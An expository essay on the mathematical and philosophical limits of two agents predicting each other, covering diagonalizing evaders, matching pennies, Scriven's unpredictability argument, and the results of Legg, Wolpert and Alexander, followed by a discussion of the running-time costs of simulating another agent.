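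If the agents communicate over an open channel, others may learn as much as they do. Romashchenko and Zimand prove that the longest secret two parties can establish over such a channel is about as long as the mutual information between their initial data. Two independent agents have practically no mutual information, so anyone who records their exchange has both source codes. Alice and Bob, however, start with 500 bits of it, and an eavesdropper who hears the slope and the first coordinate still lacks the 500-bit intercept.

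### What fresh random bits do

Two agents can keep full knowledge of each other as long as both are deterministic and receive no private input. Each can then compute the other's state at any later time, given the number of steps the other has taken.

Two agents no longer know each other fully once one of them stores unpredictable data that the other cannot see. If A privately tosses a coin 100 times and stores the results, B lacks about 100 bits of A's new state and cannot recover them by reasoning. The same happens when A stores unpredictable footage from a camera that B cannot access.

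A can restore B's knowledge by sending the results of its coin tosses, but the agents then need more and more memory. If each tosses ten coins a second and keeps every result, each has to receive ten bits a second and store twenty. After a day, each has stored about 1.7 million bits.

The agents could save this memory by discarding each result after use. B would then know A's code again, provided the result left no other trace. But B could not predict an action that depended on a coin toss unless A tossed the coin and shared the result before acting. A pseudorandom number generator avoids this problem because its output follows from a starting number that B already has as part of A's code.

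## What happens when an agent acts against the prediction made of it?

An agent that can work out the prediction made about it can do the opposite and make the prediction wrong. This trick is called diagonalization, and we can call an agent that uses it an evader. The program D in the halting problem proof is an evader. Evaders make some predictions impossible, for reasons that have little to do with how much information either agent has.

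### An evader for every predictor

Legg gives a recipe, Lemma 3.3, for building an evader against any predictor p that always returns an answer. The agent again answers yes (1) or no (0) in numbered situations, and p guesses each answer from the earlier ones. The evader's answers are

x₁ = 1 − p(no answers yet), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂),

and so on. Each answer is the opposite of p's guess, so p is wrong every time.

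Suppose p guesses whichever answer the agent has given more often so far, and guesses no when the count is tied.

1. Before the first situation the count is tied. p guesses no, so the evader answers yes.
2. Yes now leads by one to nil. p guesses yes, so the evader answers no.
3. The count is tied again. p guesses no, so the evader answers yes.

The evader goes on alternating between yes and no forever, and p never gets an answer right.

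This agent is easy to predict. In general, a second predictor can run p and reverse its guess, and it will always be right about the evader that defeats p. This second predictor is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p. So one predictor can always be right about an agent that another predictor of nearly the same complexity always gets wrong.

The evader is also at most a constant more complex than p, because we can build it from the shortest program for p and a few fixed lines that reverse each guess. It may be far simpler than p, as the alternating agent shows. So p can easily satisfy the lower bound on a predictor's complexity and still fail in every situation. The same construction also produces an evader for any more complex predictor.

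Giving p the evader's source code doesn't help either. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write an evader that runs p on the evader's own source code and does the opposite of what p predicts. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a version of this for any deterministic predictor with a guaranteed limit on its running time. The predictor has to forecast the outcome of a laboratory experiment from a description of it. The experiment runs the predictor on that description and uses the forecast to set one of its controls, so that the first bit of the outcome is the opposite of the one forecast. Without the time limit, p might run the evader to predict it, and the two would simulate each other forever.

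### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the evader wins if they differ. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) describes a repeated version that Bill Hibbard proposed as a way to measure intelligence. In that version, both players choose simultaneously in every round. Here we need only one round, played by two deterministic programs that each have the other's complete source code.

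Let m be the matcher's move and e the evader's, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose that both programs halt, predict each other correctly and act on their predictions. The matcher plays the move it expects from the evader, so m = e. The evader plays the opposite of the move it expects from the matcher, so e = 1 − m. Then m = 1 − m, which is impossible because m is either 0 or 1. Therefore, however long the programs are, at least one of them must run forever, predict wrongly or fail to act on its prediction.

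If each program decides by running the other to the end, the regress of mutual simulation returns and neither can halt. If the matcher halted, its steps would include a complete run of the evader, so the evader would halt in fewer steps than the matcher. But the evader's steps would then include a complete run of the matcher, so the matcher would halt in fewer steps than the evader, which is a contradiction.

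A time limit ends the regress, but it also determines who wins. Say the matcher abandons its unfinished simulation of the evader after a million steps and plays heads, while the evader can run for ten million. The evader has time to simulate the matcher to the end, sees heads, and plays tails. If we swap the limits, the matcher wins.

Both programs can nevertheless predict each other correctly if one of them cannot profit from it. Suppose each has the other's full source code, and the evader's program is "run the matcher and play the opposite". The matcher can tell from reading this program, without running it, that the evader will play the opposite of whatever the matcher plays. The matcher plays heads and correctly predicts tails. The evader runs the matcher, correctly predicts heads and plays tails, so the matcher loses despite its correct prediction. Matching pennies therefore rules out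 both agents profiting from their knowledge of each other, but it doesn't rule out both having that knowledge.

The same conflict can arise between machines that compute almost nothing. *Accommodating Retrocausality with Free Will* (2015) describes two laboratories in which time runs in opposite directions, each with a machine that receives the other's output as its input. One machine outputs whatever it receives, and the other outputs the opposite. If the first receives 0, it outputs 0, so the second outputs 1, which contradicts the first having received 0 from the second. Starting from 1 leads to the same kind of contradiction.

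### When both agents want to match

Now suppose both players win if the coins match. The two conditions become m = e and e = m, and both heads-heads and tails-tails satisfy them. The contradiction disappears, even though the agents know as much about each other as before and can have the same complexity.

Two matchers that each run the other will also run forever, because the argument about counting steps didn't depend on what the programs do with the answers. But suppose B's program is "run A and play the same", and A reads this program instead of running it. A sees that B will copy any move and plays heads. B runs A, gets heads and plays heads. Each has predicted the other correctly, and neither could have done better by playing tails.

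Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put this in a general form. If an agent's action depends on the prediction P, we can write the action as f(P), and a correct prediction has to satisfy

P = f(P).

For an evader, f turns yes into no and no into yes, so the equation has no solution. Rummens and Cuypers contrast the evader with a "fatalist" mechanism, which does whatever it is predicted to do, so any prediction about it is correct.

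Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) gives a pair of questions with the same structure. We ask a machine, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" If it displays "no", the true answer was yes, and if it displays "yes", the true answer was no. But if we ask whether it is about to display "yes", whichever answer it displays is true.

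Rummens and Cuypers treat the fatalist as an exception and expect equations of this kind to have no solution in general. A simple count suggests otherwise, at least for an agent that chooses from a fixed list. With two options, there are four ways to respond to a prediction: always say yes, always say no, comply, or defy. Only defiance leaves the predictor without a correct answer. With n options there are n^n possible rules, and (n − 1)^n of them never select the option that the prediction names. That is a fraction (1 − 1/n)^n of the total, which is always below 37 percent. So most rules allow a correct prediction, and a predictor that knows the rule can find one by trying each option in turn. (Agents don't pick their rules at random, of course. In a competitive game, defiance may be exactly what an agent's builder wants.)

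### Scriven's unpredictable person

The philosopher Michael Scriven built a theory of human behaviour on evaders in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He calls a person contrapredictive if proving a predictor wrong matters more to them than anything they could gain by choosing on the merits. If their options are worth between 10 and 15, proving the predictor wrong must be worth more than the difference of 5.

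In Scriven's argument, a person can act against a prediction without being told it. In one of his examples, an insurance agent rejects a driver's application after looking at the driver's record. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. In the full argument, the person has all the predictor's data and enough time to work out what they imply. If the data implied that the person would choose a certain option, the person would work out the same prediction and choose something else, making the prediction false. Scriven concludes that the data imply either a false prediction or none at all.

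Scriven distinguishes this case from forecasts that fail because they are announced, writing that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." A forecaster can avoid spoiling a forecast by keeping it secret, but Scriven's predictor has no true prediction to keep secret.

Scriven considers the reply that we can predict a person who defies predictions, because they will always do the opposite. A bystander who knows the prediction can say what the person will do if there are only two options, but with a hundred options the bystander knows only that the person will avoid the predicted one. A person with n options can be sure of defying at most n − 1 predictors at once, since n predictors could together name every option.

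Another reply is that if we knew everything about someone, they would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment in which someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is below one in a thousand, and Scriven has defied them all. This supports his claim that he can defy an announced prediction, but it doesn't show that he could work out a prediction that nobody announced.

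### Lewis and Richardson's reply

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. If a predictor fails only because it ran out of time, we learn nothing from its failure about what is predictable in principle. So Scriven has to assume that the predictor can do enough calculation to finish, and that the person, whom they call the avoider, can do enough to repeat the predictor's work. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven takes for granted that some pair of amounts is enough for both. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

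They say an ambiguity hides the premise. For any given avoider, some predictor could do enough calculation to finish, and for any given predictor, some avoider could do the same. It doesn't follow that a predictor and an avoider could both finish against each other. Legg's lemma is limited in the same way, because it shows that each predictor has an evader but not that one evader defeats every predictor.

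The Compatibility Premise is false in matching pennies. If each program must run the other to the end, each needs more steps than the other takes, which is impossible. Programs that reason about each other's code instead of running it may avoid this problem, but they still can't both finish with correct predictions and act on them, because that would require m = 1 − m for a move m that is either 0 or 1.

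Scriven might assume an avoider with no limit, who postpones the choice until the predictor has finished or clearly failed. Lewis and Richardson reply that if the avoider can be unlimited, so can the predictor. Neither would then stop calculating, which Lewis and Richardson consider impossible even in principle. They also argue that reversing the prediction doesn't help the predictor, because however often it does so, the avoider repeats the whole calculation and defies the final result. The second predictor in Legg's example succeeded by reversing p's guess only because the evader was still acting against p's prediction.

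Their reply makes the dispute depend on which agent has more resources, and work on the repeated game supports them. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard considers evaders and predictors that all work within the same time limit. Some predictor can learn to predict all of these evaders, and some evader can learn to evade all of these predictors. Hibbard describes the game as an arms race in computing power.

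Rummens and Cuypers object that speed is irrelevant. They require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a fixed time before the action and to reveal it. Without this deadline, a fast enough predictor could wait until the subject no longer has time to react, and it would be odd to call that prediction. The deadline always leaves the subject time to respond, however powerful the predictor is.

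This is correct, but it changes the problem. Rummens and Cuypers say that it makes no real difference whether the subject receives the prediction or works it out, but the two can require very different amounts of computation. A subject that receives the prediction only has to reverse it, whereas one that works it out may have to do everything the predictor did. Their version therefore doesn't answer Lewis and Richardson's objection to Scriven's claim about predictions that stay secret.

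### Predictions that reach their subject

Philosophers now call the problem the paradox of predictability, and most of the recent literature uses the version in which the subject receives the prediction. Ismael's example is a box with a red light and a green light. When the box is told which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. A predictor with complete knowledge of the past and unlimited computing power would still be wrong whatever it told the box, even though a single line of code describes everything the box does.

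Yet the predictor knows the box's behaviour perfectly: "green" produces red and "red" produces green. It can predict the output correctly when someone else chooses the input. Ismael points out that the problem arises only when the predictor's own prediction goes into the box, because the prediction then interferes with the event it is about.

The predictor may even know what will happen and be unable to say so. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a predictor that must print 0 or 1 for a subject who then chooses the opposite. The predictor prints 0 by default whenever it can't find a solution, so the subject will choose 1. Everyone can work this out in advance, including the predictor, but if it printed 1, the subject would choose 0. Rummens and Cuypers use this case against Scriven's claim that the data imply no true prediction. The data do imply one, and an observer outside the universe could state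 it without affecting the subject's choice. The problem arises only when the predictor's output reaches the subject.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, lists three conditions that together prevent a perfect predictor from coexisting with a device that acts against the prediction made of it. The predictor must make a prediction about the device, someone must feed that prediction to the device, and the device must work properly. If any of these conditions fails, the two can coexist.

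Philosophers disagree more about what the paradox implies about nature. Ismael argues that no system inside the universe could learn enough about its total state to predict everything. Dorst thinks the paradox favours the view that laws of nature merely summarize what happens. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox bears on whether deterministic systems are predictable. We don't have to settle this for two programs, since their code and data are finite and each can have a full copy of the other's.

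For two such programs, however, keeping a prediction secret may not be enough. B has A's source code and could recompute A's prediction of B, as Scriven's person does. An agent with a private password or a private coin might prevent this. Under full mutual knowledge A has nothing private, so its prediction is safe only if B can't finish the calculation before B has to act, or if B doesn't use the result to act against the prediction.

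## Which theorems rule out full knowledge in both directions?

An evader defeats one predictor, but another predictor of nearly the same complexity can predict everything the evader does. Evaders alone therefore don't rank agents so that stronger ones predict weaker ones and never the reverse. The theorems that do establish such a ranking all assume more than knowledge of one agent's source code. The agents must be able to predict a whole class of other agents, or answer any question about each other's answers, or know that everything the other believes is true.

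### Predicting every agent up to a given complexity

Under Legg's weaker standard, a predictor learns an agent if it eventually stops making mistakes about it. Legg uses this standard to ask how complex a predictor p must be if it can learn every agent whose behaviour has a complexity of at most n bits. Theorem 4.3 gives the lower bound

K(p) > n − c,

where c is an additive constant.

The diagonal construction gives p an evader that p never learns and that is at most c bits more complex than p. Since p can learn every agent of complexity up to n, the evader's complexity must exceed n, so p's complexity must exceed n − c.

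Legg's Lemma 4.2 describes a predictor that comes close to this bound. It stores a single number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on producing output forever. After seeing k actions, it predicts the next one as follows:

1. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 symbols.
2. It keeps the outputs whose first k symbols match the actions so far.
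3. It predicts the last symbol of a matching output. If two outputs match but end differently, it follows the program that comes first in a fixed order. If none match, it makes a default guess.

The predictor needs h to determine when to stop waiting for slow programs. At first, some of the h outputs may come from programs that later stop producing output. Once k is large enough, only programs that produce output forever reach k + 1 symbols. There are finitely many of these, and each wrong sequence differs from the correct one at some position, so eventually only the correct continuation matches.

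Since h is below 2^(n+1), storing it takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or 1,021 bits for n = 1,000. The simplest predictor that can learn every agent of up to 1,000 bits therefore has complexity between 1,000 and 1,021 bits, to within a constant.

Legg considers one predictor at a time, but the theorem has a consequence for two agents. Suppose A can learn every agent of complexity up to K(B) + d, and B can learn every agent of complexity up to K(A) + d. Here K(A) and K(B) are the complexities of the agents' source codes, and c now includes the fixed number of bits it takes to find the predictor inside an agent's code. Then

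K(A) > K(B) + d − c and K(B) > K(A) + d − c.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2d − 2c, so d < c. So at most one of two agents can learn every agent up to a complexity well above the other's. Adding the inequalities gives the same bound for a ring of agents in which each can learn every agent up to d bits more complex than the next one in the ring.

### Two particular agents can still predict each other

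The theorem depends on the word "every", because the class of agents that p can learn has to be large enough to include p's evader. Two particular agents can predict each other even if neither can learn such a class. For example, each of two exact copies can predict the other by working out what it would do itself.

Some agents are so hard to learn that a predictor must be almost as complex as they are. Legg builds such an agent, with a complexity of n bits plus a logarithmic term, by considering all predictors shorter than n bits. In each situation, the agent finds the predictor that has made the fewest mistakes about it so far and does the opposite of what that predictor predicts, so that predictor is wrong every time. A predictor that stopped making mistakes would eventually have the fewest and then make another, so all of them keep making mistakes forever. The result still doesn't put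 agents in a strict order, since a copy of such an agent is complex enough and can predict it.

Agents this hard to learn are also extremely slow. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every agent whose program, at least from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to reach its nth action. After n actions, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one whose output matches so far. At the hundredth action, the limit is about 10^30 steps, which would take a computer running 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years.

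So a predictor needs high complexity only for agents that nobody could run in practice. But the short predictor is also impractical, because it takes even longer to run than the agents it learns to predict. An agent that ran it before every action would exceed the limit, so two such agents could not rely on learning to predict each other.

Even if an agent can learn every agent up to complexity n, there may be no proof that it can. Legg shows that in any consistent formal system that can express such claims, no true claim of this kind is provable once n exceeds some threshold. If one were, a program could search through all proofs until it found one, then output the predictor p it was about. This program needs only a fixed number of bits plus on the order of log n bits to specify n, but p's complexity must be at least about n. Legg estimates that the threshold is on the order of 1,000 bits.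 Above it, B could never prove that A is such a predictor, even if A is one.

### Answering questions about each other's answers

Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) contains a result that does apply to two particular agents. The result covers any physical device that predicts, observes or remembers, whether or not the device runs a program.

Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device consists of two functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's initial configuration in each history, including the question put to it. The conclusion function Y gives the device's yes-or-no answer.

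A device weakly infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, the device has a setup such that it correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history with that setup. For example, a device weakly infers whether the sky will be cloudy or clear at noon if it has one setup that always gives the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another that does so for "Will it be clear?" This definition is lenient because it counts answers that are right by accident, so an impossibility result about weak inference also applies to stricter kinds of prediction.

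One device weakly infers another if it weakly infers the other's conclusion. For device A to weakly infer device B, A therefore needs one setup in which it correctly answers "Is B's conclusion yes?" and one in which it correctly answers "Is B's conclusion no?"

Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert says a device has free will, in a limited sense, if the setups of the other devices never restrict its own.

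No two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other (Theorem 1 of Wolpert's paper). *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) illustrates the main idea with an example. We ask Bob whether Alice will say yes, and we ask Alice whether Bob will say no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. Because the devices are distinguishable, there is a history in which they receive these two questions.

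This is the contradiction from matching pennies, but neither agent is trying to defeat the other. Alice becomes an evader because of the question she is trying to answer correctly.

### More computing power doesn't help

No amount of computing power lets both Bob and Alice be right, because no pair of answers is correct for both questions. Wolpert points out that the theorem would hold even for devices that could solve the halting problem, and that it doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any particular laws of physics. It also doesn't matter when the devices answer, so the theorem covers devices that observe or remember each other as well as devices that predict.

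The devices in one of Wolpert's examples compute nothing. Each cell of a rectangular grid contains a purple particle and a yellow particle, each with spin up or down. The purple device's setup is the row, and the yellow device's setup is the column. Each device's conclusion is the spin of the particle of its own color.

The purple device can infer the yellow one if the two spins agree everywhere in one row and differ everywhere in another. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, the spins would also have to agree everywhere in one column and differ everywhere in another. But the column where they always agree crosses the row where they always differ, so the spins in the shared cell would have to both agree and differ.

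Even a single device cannot infer its own conclusion, because, like Ismael's machine, it cannot correctly say whether it is about to answer no. Wolpert uses this against the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knows the present state of the universe and can calculate its entire future. If the intellect is part of the universe, there is a question about the future that it cannot be certain to answer correctly. The limit remains even if Laplace builds a second intellect to answer that question and a third to choose between the first two, because the three together form a larger device that cannot infer its own conclusion either.

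### What Wolpert's theorem leaves open

Bob and Alice can have each other's complete source code despite the conflict, as in matching pennies. If Bob runs Alice's program and repeats her answer, she can tell from his code that he will, but whichever answer she gives will be false because he repeats it. The theorem rules out only certainty that both will answer correctly.

The theorem also requires the two questions to vary independently. Suppose both agents always get the same kind of question. They can both be right by giving the same answer when each is asked whether the other will say yes, and different answers when each is asked whether the other will say no. Wolpert notes that devices that are not distinguishable can infer each other, and this is one example.

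In addition, the theorem applies only when each agent has to predict the other's prediction. If the agents' actions are separate from their predictions, each can correctly predict what the other will do. For instance, suppose both agents turn left in even-numbered situations and right in odd-numbered ones. Each can then correctly answer any question about which way the other will turn, however the questions are chosen. Newcomb's problem also separates actions from predictions, so Wolpert's theorem alone doesn't prevent the player and the predictor from predicting each other.

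With three agents, pairwise distinguishability no longer rules out mutual inference, since Wolpert proves that three pairwise distinguishable devices can infer each other in a circle. Suppose A answers questions about B, B about C, and C about A. Each agent is asked either whether the next will say "yes" or whether the next will say "no", and the "no" question always goes to none of them or to exactly two. Any two agents can then receive every combination of questions. Yet all three can always be right, because each "no" question reverses the answer around the circle, and an even number of reversals cancels out. If all three questions can vary independently, the circle is impossible, because exactly one agent could be asked the "no" question.

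### Emulating another agent

Wolpert also defines a stronger relation, modelled on how a universal machine runs other programs. Device A strongly infers device B if, for every setup of B and either question about B's answer, A has a setup that forces B into the given setup and makes A's answer correct.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose devices A and B could. A has a setup s in which its answer always equals B's. B has a setup that forces A into s and makes B's answer the opposite of A's. In a history with that setup, the two answers would have to be both equal and opposite.

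This proof relies on each device needing to control the other's setup, which two programs that merely read each other's source code can't do. Wolpert shows that a device with finitely many setups cannot strongly infer even its own copy, although an agent and its copy know each other fully in Section 3's sense.

Devices cannot strongly infer one another in a cycle of any length, so at most one device in any universe can strongly infer all the others. Wolpert combines this with the theorem about weak inference and jokingly calls the result a "monotheism theorem".

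### How much changes if the agents may sometimes be wrong

Weak inference requires certainty, and Wolpert's first theorem rules out much less without that requirement. An example in Wolpert's later paper shows that two distinguishable devices can infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect, provided the conflicting combinations of questions are rare enough.

In one version of the example, 94 percent of cases require each agent to say whether the other will say yes, and the agents then give the same answer. The other three combinations of questions come up in 2 percent of cases each, and the agents then give opposite answers. Both agents are right in 96 percent of cases. In the other 4 percent, their questions conflict, so exactly one of them is right. Each agent is always right when asked whether the other will say no, and right about 98 percent of the time when asked whether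 the other will say yes.

The limit is much stricter if the questions are statistically independent. If two fair coins choose the questions, the questions conflict half the time, and exactly one agent is wrong whenever they do. The average of the two agents' success rates therefore can't exceed 75 percent. Wolpert proves a similar bound using a score that is 1 for perfect inference and 0 for doing no better than guessing. The product of the two agents' scores is at most 1/4. Both agents can score 1/2, which means being right three quarters of the time.

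### Knowing that another agent is right

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) proves a strict order between agents based on what they know. Alexander identifies an agent with the set of statements it knows in a formal language that can also express what other agents know.

These agents are highly idealized. They have had infinite time to think and no outside input. Their knowledge is closed under logical deduction, and everything they know is true. They are also mechanical, meaning that for each agent, some program can list everything that agent knows.

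Alexander measures an agent's intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. ω + 1 and ω + 2 come next, and ω·2 and ω² come much later. There is always a larger ordinal, but no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

Some programs can serve as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only names is also a name, for the smallest ordinal above all the ordinals whose names it prints. So a program that prints only a name for 0 names 1, and a program that forever prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on names ω. A program that prints its own source code is not a name, since the ordinal it named would have to be larger than itself.

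In Alexander's definition of intelligence, some programs are names for ordinals. An agent can name an ordinal if it knows that some program naming that ordinal is a name. The agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all those it can name. No program can list all the names and nothing else, so every mechanical agent misses some names.

A totally endorses B if it meets two conditions:

- **A knows B's code.** For any property that the language can express, A knows a program that lists exactly the things that B knows to have that property.
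- **A knows B's truthfulness.** For any statement, A knows that if B knows the statement, then it is true.

Alexander's Theorem 1 is that if A totally endorses B, then A is strictly more intelligent than B. The agents also need to know the rule that a program is a name if it prints only names. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Since A knows B's code, A knows a program n that prints every program that B knows to be a name.
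2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything n prints really is a name.
3. By the rule, A knows that n is a name too.
4. The ordinal that n names is the smallest one above all those that B can name, which is B's intelligence. A can name this ordinal, so A's intelligence is higher.

Two agents therefore cannot totally endorse each other, because each would have to be more intelligent than the other. An agent cannot totally endorse itself either, a result that Alexander credits to the logician William Reinhardt. There is also no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their intelligence levels would decrease forever. This corollary should interest even readers who reject ordinals as a measure of intelligence, because its statement doesn't involve them.

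### Why knowing the code is not enough

Step 2 of the proof needs B's truthfulness. Without it, A knows only which programs B takes to be names. In Alexander's example, agent 4 knows that agent 5's mathematics professor has told agent 5 that a certain infinite ordinal exists, and that agent 5 trusts the professor. Agent 4 can conclude that agent 5 accepts the ordinal. But if agent 4 doesn't trust agent 5, it can't conclude that agent 5 is right, so it doesn't gain a name for the ordinal.

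Two agents can know each other's complete code, as the recursion theorem shows, and both may in fact be truthful. They just can't both know this about each other. Exact copies are an example. They are equally intelligent, so neither can totally endorse the other, although each has the other's code. (Löb's theorem imposes a similar limit on formal systems, which cannot in general prove that whatever they prove is true.)

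Alexander's order also has little to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose we build an agent A from a truthful agent B by adding B's code and the statement that B is truthful. A is strictly more intelligent than B, but at most a constant number of bits more complex, because a fixed procedure turns B into A. If we repeat this procedure a million times, intelligence rises at every step, but the final agent needs only a few dozen additional bits to record the number of repetitions.

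Alexander applies the theorem to an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Presumably a machine knows the code of any machine it designs. If it also knows that the new machine will never believe a mathematical falsehood, it totally endorses the new machine and must be the more intelligent of the two. Alexander takes this as a reason to be sceptical of an intelligence explosion but doesn't claim to rule one out. Two machines could each write part of a third machine's code and keep that part secret, so neither would know the whole.

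A single designer can also avoid the conclusion by giving up certainty that the program will never assert anything false. Writing a program doesn't require a proof of this, and software developers rarely have one. The measure is also narrow, since a machine could be much better than its designer at everything except naming ordinals.

### What each theorem excludes

The theorems differ in what an agent has to know and about whom:

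| Result | What the agent knows | About whom | What is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, Theorem 4.3 | How to predict, after finitely many mistakes | Every agent up to a given complexity | Two agents that can each learn every agent up to c or more bits above the other's complexity |
| Wolpert, weak inference | The right answer to either question about the other's answer | One agent whose question varies independently | Certainty that both agents answer correctly |
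| Wolpert, strong inference | The other's answer in every setup, which the agent can also impose | One agent | Two agents that emulate each other |
| Alexander, Theorem 1 | The other's code, and that everything the other knows is true | One idealized agent | Mutual endorsement and infinite chains of endorsement |

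## How much more time and memory does the predictor need?

Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length in bits, not its running time. A few-line program can count from 0 to 2^80 and then output yes, which takes about 38 million years at a billion steps a second. So a predictor can store every bit it needs and still not finish before the other agent acts.

### An argument that leaves out running time

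*Contra Anton 🏴‍☠️ on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a LessWrong post, rebuts an argument from complexity by the Twitter user @atroyn that no intelligent program can improve itself by writing a better successor. The argument defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world. A more intelligent program predicts more of the world, so it must hold more of the world's complexity. To write a more intelligent program p₂, a program p₁ would therefore have to output something more complex than itself, which the argument says no program can do.

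The last step is correct, up to a constant, if p₁ takes in nothing from outside. The post rejects the step before it, because a better predictor need not be more complex. An ideal reasoner that starts from a simple prior and updates it correctly takes little code. A worse reasoner can be far more complex, because its full description must include its particular errors. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred data points and draws straight lines between them. The second computes a parabola from the ball's initial position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and predicts better with less data.

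Some commenters defended the argument by taking p₁ to be the shortest program that reaches a certain accuracy. Any more accurate program is then at least as complex as p₁, so p₁ can write it only if their complexities are almost equal. This version works, but few programs are the shortest for their accuracy. Another commenter thought that the first program in such a series, which people would write, was unlikely to be one of them.

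Even this version ignores running time, which the post mentions only in parentheses. A commenter compared AlphaZero after one game of practice against itself with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. The two have nearly the same complexity, because their source code differs only in the number of games to play. But someone who wants a strong opponent today needs the one that has already finished practising. Similarly, a program could write a successor that makes the same predictions in a tenth of the time, which would be an improvement with no gain in complexity.

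### The cost of running another agent's code

If A has B's source code, A can find out what B will do by running it. Rao (2024), in *Lecture 5*, states the cost for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If B takes T steps to act, a general-purpose interpreter needs at most on the order of

C · T · log T

steps, where C depends on B's program but not on the situation. For a billion steps, log₂ T is about 30. The logarithm comes from a restriction on the interpreter, which has a fixed number of memory tapes while the program it runs may use more. University at Buffalo's *CSE491/596 Lecture Wed. 11/11* credits Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns with a simulation that pays this price in time but needs only a constant multiple of the memory. If A has the same kind of processor as B, it can run B's code directly, with almost no overhead.

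For some agents, no predictor can do much better than this. The reason is the time hierarchy theorem, which Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 5*, proves in the following form. Let f(n) and g(n) be two limits on the number of steps for an input of length n. If f(n) log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n), then some behaviour takes on the order of g(n) steps to compute and no program can compute it in on the order of f(n) steps. (Both limits must be ones that a program can calculate within the limit itself. Without this condition, there are strange limits f for which even 2^f steps allow nothing new.)

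The proof constructs an agent D whose situations are the texts of programs:

1. D receives the text of a program M.
2. D runs M on that same text, and stops after g(n) steps if M hasn't finished.
3. If M answered yes, D answers no. Otherwise D answers yes.

Suppose M predicts all of D's answers in about f(n) steps. We can lengthen M's text with useless lines until g(n) steps are enough to finish running M. When D receives this longer text, it runs M, gets M's prediction of D's answer, and answers the opposite. So M does not predict all of D's answers, which contradicts the assumption.

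Legg's lemma needs a new evader for each predictor, but D alone defeats every predictor that has appreciably less time. D's complexity is very low, since its program is only a few lines long. M would still fail to predict D even if it contained D's complete source code and a billion bits of other data.

However, the proof guarantees mistakes only in rare situations, when D receives a long enough version of M's own text. M could be right in all the others. If D will face only 1,000 situations, someone could calculate its answers in advance and give M a table of them. Looking up an answer takes hardly any time, so for a short list of situations A can replace computing time with stored bits.

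### Why a small advantage is enough

In the worst case, a predictor needs roughly as much time as the agent it predicts, and a little more is enough. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) concludes that computational arguments cannot rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob, because she needs only slightly more computing power than he has. He compares this to a program that takes n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n² steps.

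That comparison holds only for very large n. The interpreter's logarithmic factor is about 2 log₂ n, and n^0.0001 doesn't exceed it until n has more than 50,000 digits. If n is a million, Bob takes 10^12 steps and the logarithm is about 40, so on this kind of machine Alice needs at least 40 times Bob's computing power. If she has the same kind of processor as Bob, though, she can run his code directly, and Aaronson's "a bit more" is accurate.

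Alice must still keep her prediction from Bob until he has acted. Aaronson suggests that she seal it in an envelope, or send it to him encrypted and withhold the key. If she predicts him by running his program to the end, her calculation is longer than his. Even with her source code, he then can't repeat it before he acts unless he finds a shortcut.

### Two agents with the same time limit

Suppose A and B must each act within a million steps. As in matching pennies, they can't both decide by running the other's code to the end, and raising the limit to a trillion steps doesn't change that.

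One agent can predict the other by simulating it if the other decides early enough. Suppose B must decide within 1,000,000 steps, A decides in 20,000 without running B, and B needs 40 steps to simulate each of A's. B can then simulate A in 800,000 steps and has 200,000 left to use the result. If A took 30,000 steps, the simulation would take 1,200,000 and B would miss the deadline.

Both agents can predict each other before acting if they have a shortcut, meaning a way to work out an action without repeating every step that leads to it. A formula is one kind. Suppose that A adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N one by one and answers yes if the total is even, and that B does the same with their squares. If N is a trillion, each has a trillion additions to do. But the totals are

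N(N + 1)/2 and N(N + 1)(2N + 1)/6,

so each can work out the other's answer with a few multiplications, long before either has finished its own sum.

Symmetry is another shortcut. Two exact copies whose source code is ten million characters long can confirm in about ten million steps that they are identical, even if reaching a decision takes 10^15 steps. But unless they have some other shortcut, each learns what the other will do only when its own calculation ends.

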